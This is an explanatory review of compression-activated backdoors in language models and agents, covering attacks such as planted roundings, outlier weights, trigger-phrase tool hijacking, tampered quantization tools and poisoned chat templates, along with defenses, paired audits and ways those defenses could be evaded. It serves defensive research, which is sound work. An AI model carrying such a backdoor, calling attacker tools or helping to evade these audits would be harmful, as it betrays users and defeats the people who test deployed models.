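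The weakness of this measure is that it falls to zero whenever both platforms produce the same character, whichever one that is. In the code attack, the equivalent could be a model that writes vulnerable code on every platform or on none. Wang and colleagues found the worse outcome when they raised the precision of their compromised models. Normal and optimized execution then agreed almost perfectly, but 77% of the time they agreed on the attacker's answer. Higher precision had turned a hidden backdoor into an ordinary one, which an auditor could find only by using the trigger. Fine-tuning the later layers on trusted data worked far better, reducing the success rate to 2% or less on every model.

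Higher precision doesn't stop the attack by Möller and colleagues either. In 32-bit arithmetic, the attack succeeded at least 94% of the time on every pair of chips that computed different results, because a near-tie can be so close that even the smallest differences decide it.

Cooper and colleagues' software, ReproFuse, prevents the differences from arising by fixing the order of additions based only on the shape of the matrices and by avoiding the chips' undocumented matrix units. In seven test calculations, it produced identical bits on three generations of Nvidia GPU, whereas with LayerCast no calculation matched on all three. ReproFuse also ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

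Nobody has tested ReproFuse against a backdoor. It covers a language model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, but leaves attention and some smaller operations to other software, whose results could still vary between chips. Like higher precision, it would not remove malicious behavior from the weights. But if every operation gave identical results on both chips, a test on the auditor's chip would also hold for the user's, provided both ran the same software.

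## Repairing language models before or after quantization

A quantization-conditioned backdoor is inactive in the full-precision checkpoint, so a defender can use that checkpoint as a reference for how the quantized model should behave. *ReQOR* assumes a defender who has no trusted copy of the original model and cannot tell whether the checkpoint is compromised. This defender has to repair every model, including clean ones, so any loss of ordinary performance matters even if the repair always works.

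Researchers have tested five such repairs on language models. Random noise, QVec, FlipGuard and QuantGuard change the weights before the user quantizes them, while ReQOR adds a correction to the quantized model. All five need the full-precision checkpoint, and none is designed to remove an ordinary backdoor that is already active in it.

### Random noise

The simplest repair adds a little random noise to every weight before quantization. This works if the malicious behavior depends on the exact roundings the attacker planned and the model's ordinary abilities tolerate small changes. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. Adding noise of 0.02 raises it to 0.36, which rounds to 0.4, but the same noise would not change how a weight of 0.31 rounds. Noise therefore mostly affects weights near the ends of their rounding intervals, which is where the attacker's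 repair stage leaves weights when the projection stops them from moving further.

*ReQOR* tested three levels of noise on models attacked in INT8, NF4 and FP4. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced the models' MMLU scores to 23–27%, about what guessing would give. Noise of 0.001 lowered the average attack success rate from 53% to 1%. Noise of 0.0001 lowered it to 7%, but one attack still succeeded 48% of the time. Noise of 0.001 probably worked better because rounding intervals in language models are often narrower than that, so it moves many weights out of their intervals, while noise of 0.0001 mostly affects weights already near the end of an interval.

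Adding too little noise can make an attack more effective than adding none. When researchers used adversarial contrastive learning (ACL), the attack by Song and colleagues, to make Qwen2.5-1.5B refuse harmless requests, the INT8 version refused 54.7% of them without noise and 84.0% with noise of 0.0001. In FP4, the attack essentially failed without noise, with a refusal rate of 1.3%, but the same amount of noise raised the rate to 29.3%.

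### QVec

QVec, which Yang and colleagues introduced in June 2026, moves each weight in a calculated direction instead of a random one. It first quantizes the checkpoint to find the rounding error:

δ = Q(W) − W

It then quantizes W − αδ instead of W, where α sets the strength of the correction. Adding all of δ to the checkpoint gives the malicious quantized model, and adding part of it gives a partly malicious one. Subtracting some of δ should therefore move the model away from the malicious behavior.

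Take a step of 0.1 and an α of 0.3. A weight of 0.34 rounds to 0.3, so δ is −0.04. Subtracting 0.3 × −0.04 raises the weight to 0.352, which rounds to 0.4. A weight of 0.32 has a δ of −0.02 and moves only to 0.326, which still rounds to 0.3. The correction always pushes a weight away from its rounded value, and it flips the rounding if the original error was larger than

s / (2(1 + α))

For these values the threshold is about 0.038. If rounding errors are spread evenly between zero and half a step, QVec flips about 23% of the weights. With evenly spaced values and a fixed step, QVec therefore flips the weights with the largest rounding errors. This is much like the image-classifier defense in *Nearest Is Not Dearest*, but QVec has no term that preserves each layer's output.

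Yang and colleagues interpret δ differently, as a direction that encodes the malicious task. They found that quantizing an attacked model consistently made the malicious answers more likely, while quantizing a clean model had little effect on them. They also shuffled the entries of δ within each layer, which preserves the size of the correction but applies each entry to the wrong weight. The real δ worked best with α between 0.2 and 0.4, while the shuffled version needed about 0.8. They conclude that the direction matters, but the number of flips may explain much of the difference in α. If errors are evenly distributed, a shuffled δ with α at 0.8 flips about 20% of the weights, close to the 23% that the real δ flips with α at 0.3.

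They tested QVec on the 2024 attack, using Gemma-2B for two behaviors. Each cell shows the rate of the malicious behavior, then the MMLU score:

| Behavior | Format | No defense | Noise (0.001) | QVec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted keyword | LLM.int8() | 92.9% / 39.3% | 2.7% / 37.9% | 0.1% / 38.2% |
| Planted keyword | FP4 | 80.4% / 35.5% | 0.1% / 35.0% | 0.1% / 34.5% |
| Planted keyword | NF4 | 89.3% / 38.9% | 0.1% / 30.7% | 0.1% / 31.9% |
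| Refusal | LLM.int8() | 25.9% / 39.1% | 7.2% / 38.7% | 3.4% / 36.1% |
| Refusal | FP4 | 60.7% / 33.3% | 3.7% / 32.8% | 10.3% / 30.1% |
| Refusal | NF4 | 39.5% / 38.8% | 7.1% / 33.5% | 6.9% / 39.6% |

QVec and noise were about equally effective here, but QVec did clearly better against the insecure-code attack on StarCoder-1b. After QVec, the quantized models wrote secure code 77–90% of the time, compared with 48–67% after noise and 3–5% with no defense. QVec made the quantized models more secure than their reference, the attacked full-precision checkpoints, which wrote secure code only 49–80% of the time. QVec may have overshot because the attacker's repair stage trained the checkpoint to write secure code, and moving away from the malicious quantized model could exaggerate the effect of that training.

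### What QVec costs

Yang and colleagues describe QVec as preserving MMLU performance, but scores fall by an average of 2.4 points across the six rows of their table. The changes range from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 0.8.

*ReQOR* found larger losses on four other models, from 4.87 points on Llama-3.2-3B to 11.44 on Gemma-2-2B. It used an α of 0.3 for every model and format, whereas Yang and colleagues adjusted α for each one. The fixed value worked especially badly at 4 bits. On Qwen2.5-3B, QVec lowered scores by an average of 0.6 points in INT8 but 8.0 in the two 4-bit formats. After one ACL attack, it reduced the 4-bit models' MMLU scores to about 25%, the level of guessing. Their harmful compliance fell to zero, but they were no longer useful. QVec's normal procedure checks ordinary performance before accepting a value of α, so it should have rejected 0.3 in this case.

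The choice of model also explains part of the difference. Gemma-2B scored only about 12 points above guessing before the repair, so it had few points to lose. QVec's average loss of 2.4 points was about a fifth of that margin. At the fixed setting, the loss was 16–19% of the margin for three of the four models in *ReQOR* and about half for Gemma-2-2B. As a share of the margin, the tuned results are clearly better only than the one for Gemma-2-2B.

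### FlipGuard and QuantGuard

The same four researchers developed FlipGuard and QuantGuard in 2026. FlipGuard alters the weights with the largest quantization errors, assuming that they carry the backdoor. *ReQOR* ran it at a setting of 15%, presumably the share of weights it alters. If errors are evenly distributed, QVec flips about 23% of roundings with α at 0.3. FlipGuard left more of the attack in place than QVec did but lowered MMLU scores less, as one would expect from a milder version of a similar repair.

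QuantGuard chooses the roundings by optimization. Zheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Rounding Trap*, give each weight a variable that controls which way it rounds. Rounding up or down is an all-or-nothing choice, which gradient descent cannot adjust gradually, so they use a smooth version of it during training. The objective combines three goals:

- It encourages reversed roundings, guided by the size of the rounding error.
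- It keeps the model's output probabilities close to the original's.
- It keeps the weights themselves close to the original's.

QuantGuard resembles the earlier defense in *Nearest Is Not Dearest*, but it compares the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs rather than the outputs of individual layers. It also leaves the quantization software unchanged, because it prepares the checkpoint in advance so that ordinary rounding should produce the safer result. It assumes that the attack depends on a precise alignment between the weights and the rounding boundaries, and that some other set of roundings preserves the model's abilities.

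Zheng and colleagues tested QuantGuard on six language models in INT8, FP4 and NF4, with insecure code, planted content and refusals as the malicious behaviors. They report that it reduced attack success to about the level of a clean model.

### How ReQOR corrects each layer

ReQOR leaves the rounded weights unchanged and corrects each layer's output. To find the correction, it gives the full-precision and quantized versions of a layer the same input and records the difference between their outputs. The inputs come from the quantized model as it responds to 50 ordinary prompts. Using the same input separates that layer's error from errors in earlier layers. If the two models ran separately, a difference in the tenth layer's output could come from errors in the first nine.

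The next step is to find the directions in which the two versions' outputs differ most. Suppose a layer has two outputs, and three sample inputs produce differences of (0.9, 0.1), (−1.1, 0) and (1.0, −0.1). Nearly all the difference is in the first output, so correcting that output removes most of it. A real layer can have thousands of outputs, and a direction is a weighted combination of them. A standard decomposition ranks the directions by how much of the difference each one accounts for.

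For an input x, the repaired layer then computes

Q(W)x + BBᵀ(W − Q(W))x

The columns of B are the chosen directions. Multiplying the difference W − Q(W) by BBᵀ keeps the part that lies along those directions and discards the rest. The repaired layer then matches the full-precision layer in the chosen directions and the quantized layer in all others. Bᵀ(W − Q(W)) is a thin matrix that can be computed once and stored, so the correction has the same form as a LoRA adapter and needs no training. Users run the correction alongside the quantized model and no longer need the full-precision weights.

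The small version of ReQOR keeps 32 directions per layer, and the full version keeps every direction that appeared in the samples. The choice of directions matters much more than their number. In tests on three combinations of attack, behavior and model, keeping the 32 main directions reduced attack success to 0%. Keeping 32 random directions from the same samples left it at 12–85%, compared with 18–89% without a defense. One well-chosen direction per layer also reduced it to 0%. Using the main direction of the weight errors, without considering the layer's inputs, left an average success rate of 30%.

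*ReQOR* also found that layers in these attacked models differed more from their full-precision versions than layers in clean models did, and that the differences were concentrated in fewer directions. This does not prove that those directions are specific to the backdoor. Corrections based on weight errors also removed nearly all the malicious behavior when they used 32 directions.

ReQOR's correction closely resembles existing methods for recovering accuracy lost in quantization, and under some conditions it is mathematically identical to two of them, QERA and EoRA. In a test on one INT8 model with a single direction per layer, ReQOR and the exact version of QERA both left an attack success rate of 6.7% with inputs from the full-precision model and 0% with inputs from the quantized one. An important part of ReQOR's contribution is therefore that it samples layer inputs under the conditions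 in which the backdoor is active.

### Results against the interval attacks

The main comparison covers Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. The attacks were the 2024 method, Q-Misalign by Dong and colleagues, and ACL, all of which keep weights within their rounding intervals. Each attack planted a brand name, refusals of harmless requests, or compliance with harmful ones. *ReQOR* averages the results over INT8, NF4 and FP4, which gives 36 combinations of model, attack and behavior. The table summarizes them, with the change in MMLU measured against the undefended quantized models:

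| Defense | Average attack success | Highest attack success | Change in MMLU, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 100% | – |
| Noise (0.001) | 1.0% | 10.9% | −2.7 to +0.7 |
| Noise (0.0001) | 7.4% | 47.6% | +0.5 to +2.7 |
| QVec | 0.9% | 6.2% | −11.4 to −4.9 |
| FlipGuard | 6.7% | 33.1% | −2.9 to −0.4 |
| QuantGuard | 2.3% | 63.0% | −0.3 to +1.4 |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 1.7% | 11.8% | +0.5 to +2.3 |
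| ReQOR, full | 0.9% | 11.3% | +0.9 to +3.2 |

Well-chosen noise, the simplest repair, suppressed these attacks about as well as full ReQOR and slightly better than the small version. ReQOR has the advantage in ordinary performance because its correction restores some of the accuracy that quantization removes, which raised MMLU scores on all four models. It also preserved performance on clean models, which is important for a defender who has to repair every model.

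QuantGuard's 63.0% attack success rate comes from a single combination, ACL-induced harmful compliance in Gemma-2-2B. Few users would have adopted those attacked checkpoints, which scored only about 25% on MMLU even before quantization, compared with 56.6% for the original model, so the result has little bearing on real use. Without that combination, the average attack success rate against QuantGuard is 0.6%, the lowest of all the defenses.

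ReQOR's own worst result came from the ACL refusal attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B. After full ReQOR, the INT8 model still refused 30.7% of harmless requests, although the full-precision checkpoint refused none. QuantGuard reduced the rate to 1.3%. So full ReQOR does not guarantee that the quantized model will behave like its reference, even against attacks it usually stops.

### Results against planted outliers

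The outlier attack, in which very large planted weights make their neighbors round to zero, separates the defenses much more clearly. *ReQOR* tested five repairs on the eight combinations of model and format in which the attack worked:

| Defense | Average attack success | Highest attack success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.17% | 96.00% | 63.40% |
| Noise (0.001) | 58.67% | 78.67% | 62.02% |
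| QVec | 65.58% | 94.67% | 62.25% |
| QuantGuard | 69.42% | 92.00% | 63.29% |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 6.92% | 28.67% | 63.58% |
| ReQOR, full | 0.33% | 1.33% | 63.95% |

Changing the roundings does little when a planted outlier has made the quantization step large. Suppose the outlier has raised the step to 2, so that a weight of 0.3 rounds to 0. Its δ is −0.3, and QVec with α at 0.3 moves it to 0.39, which still rounds to 0. Adding noise of 0.001 doesn't change the result either. QuantGuard could round the weight up to 2, the next allowed value, but that is nearly seven times the original. ReQOR can restore a value close to 0.3, which no choice of rounding can, because its correction is separate from the quantized weights and can take any value.

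Yang and colleagues had reached a more optimistic conclusion about QVec, their defense. They designed an attack that planted large weights to weaken it, and QVec still reduced the rate at which Gemma-2B produced a planted keyword from 89.7% to 0.33%. But their attack added outliers to the 2024 interval attack, so it still depended on preserving particular roundings, and flipping enough of them could break it. The outlier attack in *ReQOR*'s test does not need precise roundings.

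The small version of ReQOR was less reliable than its average suggests. With it, the attack succeeded at most 2% of the time in six of the eight cases, but Qwen2.5-7B still complied with 22.0% of harmful requests in NF4 and 28.7% in FP4. Qwen2.5-7B was the largest model in the study, and the small version's 32 directions may have been too few for it. *ReQOR* did not test intermediate numbers of directions against this attack.

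### The memory cost of a full repair

Noise, QVec, FlipGuard and QuantGuard add nothing to the size of the quantized model. ReQOR's correction does. Averaged over the four models in the main comparison and the three formats, memory use was:

| Version | Memory |
|---|---|
| Quantized, no defense | 2.81 GiB |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 2.90 GiB |
| ReQOR, full | 4.90 GiB |
| Full precision, 32-bit | 9.74 GiB |

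The small version adds about 3%. The full version uses half as much memory as the 32-bit checkpoint, but language models normally run in 16 bits, which would take about 4.87 GiB. Full ReQOR therefore loses essentially all the memory that quantization saves over 16 bits. A user with that much memory could run the 16-bit model instead and avoid triggering the backdoor.

Using fewer sample prompts makes the full correction smaller, because fewer directions appear in the samples. On Qwen2.5-3B, average attack success stayed below 1% with as few as 10 prompts, but this test covered only the 2024 attack. Using more than 32 directions, with the number chosen to fit the available memory, may be the better compromise.

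### Choosing settings without knowing the attack

A repair can look better in a paper than in use if researchers tune it by measuring attack success. They know which attack they planted, so they can try several settings and keep the one that stops it. A defender who doesn't know what behavior to look for can't do this. *ReQOR* raises this objection to QVec, FlipGuard and adding noise, but not to QuantGuard.

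The objection applies to only part of QVec's procedure. For each candidate α, Yang and colleagues first check that the model keeps a set share of its ordinary performance, both before and after quantization. A defender can do that with any standard benchmark. Their algorithm then picks the acceptable α with the lowest attack success rate. A defender could instead pick the largest acceptable α, but Yang and colleagues did not report how well that would work.

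A similar rule could work for noise, with the defender increasing it until ordinary performance starts to fall. In *ReQOR*'s tests, a noise level of 0.001 was effective against interval attacks on all four models, so a defender would not have needed to tune it for each one. But some attacks may have no effective level. When Yang and colleagues applied three noise levels to a 4-bit ResNet-18 with the backdoor of Hong and colleagues, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 never fell below 96%, even at a level that reduced clean accuracy by 8 points.

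*ReQOR* used the same settings for every attack and took its choice of 32 directions from earlier work on quantization accuracy. In its three main test cases, attack success fell to 0% whether the sample text was everyday instructions, dialogues, mathematics problems or programming tasks. In two harder cases, attack success was 1.1–10.9% with the small version, depending on the text, and at most 1.7% with the full version.

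### An attacker who expects ReQOR

Nobody has tested ReQOR against an attacker who plans for it, and *ReQOR* names this as an open problem. The method corrects only the directions of disagreement that appear when the quantized model handles ordinary prompts. An attacker could try to train a model whose harmful differences barely appear on such prompts.

An attacker could try to evade ReQOR with an input trigger. None of the attacks in these comparisons used one. The quantized models misbehaved on a broad range of requests, and the disagreement was visible even on harmless samples. A backdoor like AgentQ's, which activates only on a chosen phrase, might use directions that the defender's samples never reveal. The small version of ReQOR would be more vulnerable because it keeps only 32 directions. Even the full version covers only the directions in the samples, which spanned an average of 29%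 of each layer's input dimensions in *ReQOR*'s experiments.

Restoring every direction would remove this vulnerability, because each layer would then match its full-precision version on any input. But a correction that large, stored at full precision, would take more memory than the original layer.

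## Testing the model that is deployed

Repairing a model doesn't show whether it was compromised or whether the repair worked, so someone still has to test the weights that users will run. Testing the full-precision checkpoint is still useful because it can expose an ordinary backdoor and provides a record of how the model should behave. But many checkpoints quantize to the same model, and Dardini and colleagues point out that certifying one doesn't guarantee how the others behave. Those others usually include the rounded weights that users run.

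Dardini and colleagues also suggest directly comparing the model's outputs before and after quantization. In their political test, summaries by the attacked Llama-3.2-1B moved 0.33 to the right on a 0-to-1 scale after NF4 quantization, a shift that could not have been measured by testing only the original checkpoint.

### The paired audit

A paired audit runs the same test inputs through the full-precision checkpoint and the deployed model and compares the results. Li and colleagues propose a version for adapters alongside QHijack-LoRA, their adapter attack. The defender sorts labeled inputs into groups, such as requests that a filter should block and requests that it should pass, and lists the acceptable answers to each input. The defender then runs every input with the adapter attached first to the full-precision base model and then to the quantized one, using identical prompts and no randomness.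 For each group c, the harmful rate is

H_c = (inputs with an acceptable answer before quantization and an unacceptable one after) / (all inputs in the group)

The audit rejects the adapter if this rate exceeds a chosen tolerance in any group. An answer that the software can't read counts as unacceptable. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's target or have a trusted adapter for comparison.

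Suppose a group has 50 inputs, and the model answers 45 of them correctly before quantization. Afterward, it gets 3 of those 45 wrong but corrects 3 of its 5 earlier mistakes. Its accuracy is 90% both times, but the harmful rate, the share of inputs that went from right to wrong, is 3/50, or 6%, so an audit with a 5% tolerance would reject the quantized model. Pooling groups could hide this failure. If this were one of ten equal groups and the other nine had no new errors, the harmful rate over all 500 inputs would be only 0.6%, which is within the tolerance.

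### How well the audit worked

Li and colleagues audited their malicious and honest adapters on three tasks with five quantization methods, using 60 inputs per group and repeating each audit with 100 different batches. The audit rejected the malicious adapter every time in 14 of the 15 combinations of task and method, and 99% of the time in the other. Under AWQ, it wrongly rejected the honest sentiment adapter in 4% of batches and the honest function-calling adapter in 1%. It never rejected an honest adapter in the other 13 combinations.

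These results depend on generous tolerances of 12.5% for moderation and 50% for the other two tasks. A stricter tolerance would be hard to use. On the sentiment task, AWQ lowered the honest adapter's F1 score from 95.6% to 78.7%, and in the batches that failed, ordinary rounding had spoiled more than half of the answers in at least one group. But with a 50% tolerance, an attacker could corrupt 40% of a group and still pass the test.

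An attacker could also pick a narrow target. If a backdoor corrupts 80% of requests on one subject, and that subject makes up a tenth of a group, the group's harmful rate is only 8%, which would pass the moderation audit. Testing smaller groups would expose the backdoor but require more labeled inputs in total. Even if none of 60 inputs produces a harmful output, the true rate could be as high as about 5%, at the 95% confidence level.

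Li and colleagues then tried to repair the malicious adapters. They scaled down the adapter's contribution, pruned its smallest numbers, or fine-tuned it on the quantized base model with up to 256 trusted examples per task. The table shows the average attack success rate over the five quantization methods, followed by the F1 score on ordinary inputs:

| Repair | Moderation | Sentiment | Function calling |
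|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% / 94.4% | 98.5% / 87.5% | 94.4% / 93.2% |
| Scaling to 75% | 19.3% / 94.4% | 68.3% / 85.5% | 22.7% / 98.8% |
| Scaling to 50% | 10.3% / 93.8% | 29.7% / 65.7% | 0.2% / 99.1% |
| Pruning 30% | 67.7% / 94.4% | 98.5% / 86.1% | 93.0% / 94.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 5.9% / 93.0% | 0.5% / 86.9% | 0% / 99.0% |

Fine-tuning worked best, but it requires trusted labels and a separate run for each quantization setting. In the moderation task, the fine-tuned model gave fewer wrong "safe" verdicts than the honest adapter, whose rate averaged 8.2%. Halving the adapter's contribution requires neither labels nor separate runs and worked well on two tasks, but it ruined the sentiment classifier.

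### Triggers missing from the tests

A paired audit can find only the differences that its inputs trigger. QHijack-LoRA targets whole categories of ordinary input, so a good labeled sample will include some of its targets. AgentQ, Liu and Yan's attack on tool-using agents, is harder to catch because it activates only on a specific phrase. In their main tests, an audit that left out the phrase would have missed the tool-selection backdoor in all six models.

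The argument-injection backdoor was less well hidden. On average, it fired on about 9% of requests without the trigger, and on as many as 13% in some models and formats. An audit of ordinary requests might detect this. An auditor should also give the agent its real list of tools, because one quantized agent called the attacker's tool without a trigger when that tool was on the list.

Liu and Yan recommend searching for triggers as well as comparing the two versions. The search may not need to find the exact words. On Hammer2.1-1.5B, the tool-selection attack succeeded 90% of the time with the original phrase and 79% after they reworded the whole sentence around it. But they didn't test a search, and the number of possible phrases is enormous.

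### Safety changes without an attacker

Quantization can also change how a model handles harmful requests even when no one has planted a backdoor. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 versions of six models with up to about seven billion weights. In nine quantized versions, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, while a standard measure of text quality fell by less than 2 points or rose. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, although the study included only 11 versions made with those methods.

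The largest drop was in Llama-3.2-1B under GPTQ, whose refusals fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8. Such a large rise in a model that has lost precision is another reason not to rely on the score as a measure of quality. The size of the drops also depends on which judge labels the answers. According to the study's main language-model judge, the largest change in refusals was 57 points under AWQ and 51 under GPTQ, and no Q4_K_M or Q5_K_M version changed by more than 3 points.

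Quantization doesn't always make a model less safe. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found changes in opposite directions in two small chat models:

- Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful answers more often at 4 bits when Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. The rate rose from 18.0% to 24.2%.
- Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around safety training) at 4 bits, compared with 45.0% at 16 bits. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style.

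A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change. Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size. On average these had almost no effect, whereas scaling the real errors up or down changed behavior roughly in proportion. The effect therefore depends on the particular pattern of rounding errors, and the number of bits is a poor guide to safety. Kaya's Q4_K_M files showed neither change, in line with Kadadekar's results for that format. However, a format that is reliable with models nobody has tampered with can still be attacked, as the 2025 GGUF attack showed for Q4_K_M.

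### Choosing a control

Kaya's results also show that a paired audit could easily raise a false alarm. Quantizing the three models to 8 bits barely affected how well they predicted text, but it changed the verdict (harmful or not) on 3–10% of the answers with a supplied opening. Most of these changes canceled out. In Qwen2.5-3B, 9.6% of verdicts changed but the harmful rate rose by only 0.7 points, so about 5% of the answers became harmful and slightly fewer became harmless. An audit with a 5% tolerance could reject this version because of ordinary noise. Short labels like those in Li and colleagues' tasks probably change less often than the verdict on a long answer that starts compliantly.

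Kaya recommends measuring the net change in the rate and comparing it with the same figure for an 8-bit version. A net figure can hide new errors because corrections cancel them out, as the 50-input example shows. Comparing the share of answers that become harmful at each precision would be safer. At 4 bits, 68 of Qwen2.5-3B's 562 answers (12%) became harmful, more than twice the 8-bit rate.

An 8-bit copy of a suspect checkpoint is a poor control because several attacks prepare one checkpoint to misbehave at both 8 and 4 bits. A better control is a trusted model of the same family, quantized in the same way. Without one, an auditor can still refuse to deploy a model that became less safe after quantization.

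### The return of unlearned knowledge

Unlearning is training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model, such as private data or instructions for making weapons. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that quantizing the model can bring that knowledge back. In one example, quantization raised the model's retention of that material to about 89%.

Quantization can undo unlearning through the same many-to-one rounding that attackers exploit. Unlearning methods usually change the weights very little, to protect the model's other abilities. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.27 to 0.29 and the quantization step is 0.1, both values round to 0.3, so the quantized weight doesn't change. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) calculates that steps at 8 bits are about 16 times smaller than at 4 bits, so 8-bit models often preserve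 the change. An unlearned checkpoint, like an attacked one, can therefore pass a test at full precision and fail it at 4 bits.

Later work confirms the problem but suggests that it depends on the method. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that NF4 quantization brought back forgotten knowledge after every gradient-based method it tested, though the measured recovery was small (0.06 to 0.07). *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) traces the failure to directions in which small weight changes sharply affect forgetting. Accounting for these directions during quantization made forgetting substantially more durable. *KUDA* (2026), which introduces another unlearning method, reports no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, including on a test of hazardous knowledge. A developer who relies on unlearning for safety should still ask the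 deployed model about the deleted subject.

### How many versions need testing

A company that serves one model in one format can audit the model in that format. A developer who publishes a checkpoint has a harder task, because users will convert it to many formats. Compiler and chip differences can also activate backdoors, so even identical weights may need testing on the software and hardware that will run them. Three formats, two software versions and four types of chip already make 24 combinations. Li and colleagues advise repeating the audit whenever the configuration changes.

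Choosing an unusual quantization format does not reliably remove the need for this testing. Dardini and colleagues made their INT8 attack on the translation model NLLB-200 transfer better to NF4 by leaving the word embeddings and output layer out of the repair stage. This raised the share of friend-or-foe terms swapped in NF4 from 46% to 72%. The same change made little difference on M2M100.

Quick screening could help decide which versions to test first. Kadadekar's index measures how much the wording and length of a model's refusals change after quantization. It flagged all nine versions described above, plus a borderline one, and rated 23 of the 45 quantized versions as low-risk. But Kadadekar calibrated the index on those same versions, and one of its four components alone flagged nine of the ten. The index also measures only refusals, so it would miss an agent that leaks data.

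### Inspecting the weights

Examining the weights doesn't require guessing the right test inputs, but it revealed nothing about AgentQ. Liu and Yan looked for weights unusually close to a rounding boundary and found 1.9% in both the clean and the attacked model, about what chance would produce. They also measured how much of the weights' variation lay in a single direction, which their low-rank tampering might have increased, and got 0.105 for both models. These and two other statistics matched to three or four significant figures. The tampering changed the weights by only about 3% of their overall size, spread over hundreds of millions of weights.

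Liu and Yan argue that their repair stage never drives weights toward the boundaries. But projection can leave weights at the boundaries, so the boundary check could still detect attacks with a longer or more forceful repair.

Malicious adapters were equally hard to distinguish from honest ones. The overall size of the malicious moderation adapter's weights was 14.85, compared with 14.82 for the honest adapter. A small difference is expected because Li and colleagues made the malicious adapter by briefly retraining the honest one.

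Inspecting a model's internal activity cannot easily replace testing its behavior. Kadadekar found that the direction associated with refusing harmful requests was almost unchanged in every quantized version tested, including those that had lost most of their refusals.

### Backdoors planted by the quantization tool

All these comparisons treat the full-precision checkpoint as the suspect. QuRA, the tampered quantization tool that Chen and colleagues built in 2025, instead starts from an honest checkpoint and a small set of the user's sample data. It works on both image and text classifiers. For images, the malicious code follows three steps:

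1. It adds a patch to copies of the sample images and adjusts the patch until the model leans toward the attacker's class.
2. It works out which way to round each weight to strengthen the backdoor and which way to preserve accuracy. Where the two agree, it uses that direction. Where they conflict, it favors the backdoor for only a small share of the weights (3% for image models at 4 bits).
3. It rounds the remaining weights so that each layer's output on clean images stays close to the original.

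In a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-100, the backdoor worked every time at 4 bits and 83.6% of the time at 8 bits. At 4 bits, accuracy was only 0.9 points lower than with normal quantization. In a small vision transformer, the backdoor worked nearly 100% of the time even at 8 bits.

QuRA relies on gradients, which tools for quantizing large language models don't normally provide. *LLMQuA* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by altering the quantized weights directly to change how the model interprets chosen tokens. The attack lowered a model's accuracy at content moderation by up to 67.9% on examples it had classified correctly. In another test, it made models refuse more than 90% of targeted requests. The average loss of general ability was negligible.

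When the quantization code is malicious, testing or repairing the original checkpoint can't help because the checkpoint is clean. A paired audit can still help, since the clean checkpoint is a sound reference, but the tests would have to include the trigger. In QuRA, the trigger is a patch that the malicious code creates during quantization.

A more promising approach is to repeat the conversion with an independent copy of the tool and compare the two results. For GPTQ and other calibrated methods, this also requires the same sample data and settings.

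### Signatures and local conversion

A digital signature shows who approved a file and whether anyone has changed it since. It gives no assurance about the model's behavior, as a publisher can sign a poisoned checkpoint or the output of a tampered tool in good faith. Quantizing the model oneself removes the need to trust a stranger's conversion, but it will activate a backdoor already waiting in the checkpoint. The protection depends on where the tampering took place:

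| Source of the backdoor | Checking the signature | Quantizing with a trusted tool | Testing the deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned checkpoint | No help | Activates the backdoor | Can reveal it |
| Tampered quantization tool | No help if the tool's user signed the file | Avoids it | Can reveal it |
| File altered after signing | Detects the change | Avoids it | Can reveal it |

Users also download more than the weights. *BadTemplate* (2026) adds a backdoor without any training by placing it in the chat template, the text pattern that wraps each message before it reaches the model. GGUF files usually include such a template, so auditors should run the complete package.

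Some developers now publish low-precision weights. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 with most of their weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit format. If a developer tests the same weights that users run, there is no later rounding step for an attacker to exploit. The risk returns when users fine-tune the weights or convert them again, for example to a smaller GGUF format. Releasing low-precision weights does not stop a dishonest publisher from planting an ordinary backdoor, although testing the released weights can find it.

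### Official evaluations and real-world cases

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It ran the model on rented Nvidia H200 and B200 chips with the developer's recommended settings. This tested one realistic deployment, so the results don't necessarily apply to a 4-bit conversion made by someone else. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, lists an agreement under which CAISI will support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI. The time of purchase would be a good time to test the deployed model, because the buyer can specify the format, software and hardware.

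The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes model evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle." A developer could reasonably read this as a reason to test again after quantization. But the European Commission notes that the chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models, so it doesn't apply to a volunteer who converts a model to GGUF or a business that downloads the file.

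Researchers built all the compression-activated backdoors described here for their own experiments. Liu and Yan say that they don't claim any public checkpoint is poisoned, and Dardini and colleagues did not measure how common such attacks are. The lack of a known case is weak evidence of safety, because few people run the tests that would find one.

Attackers have already gained the kind of access that QuRA requires. Chen and colleagues cite two cases, neither involving a quantization backdoor: a supply-chain attack on Python software that compromised more than 170,000 users, and a 2024 incident in which an intern at ByteDance allegedly planted malicious code in the company's AI training system.
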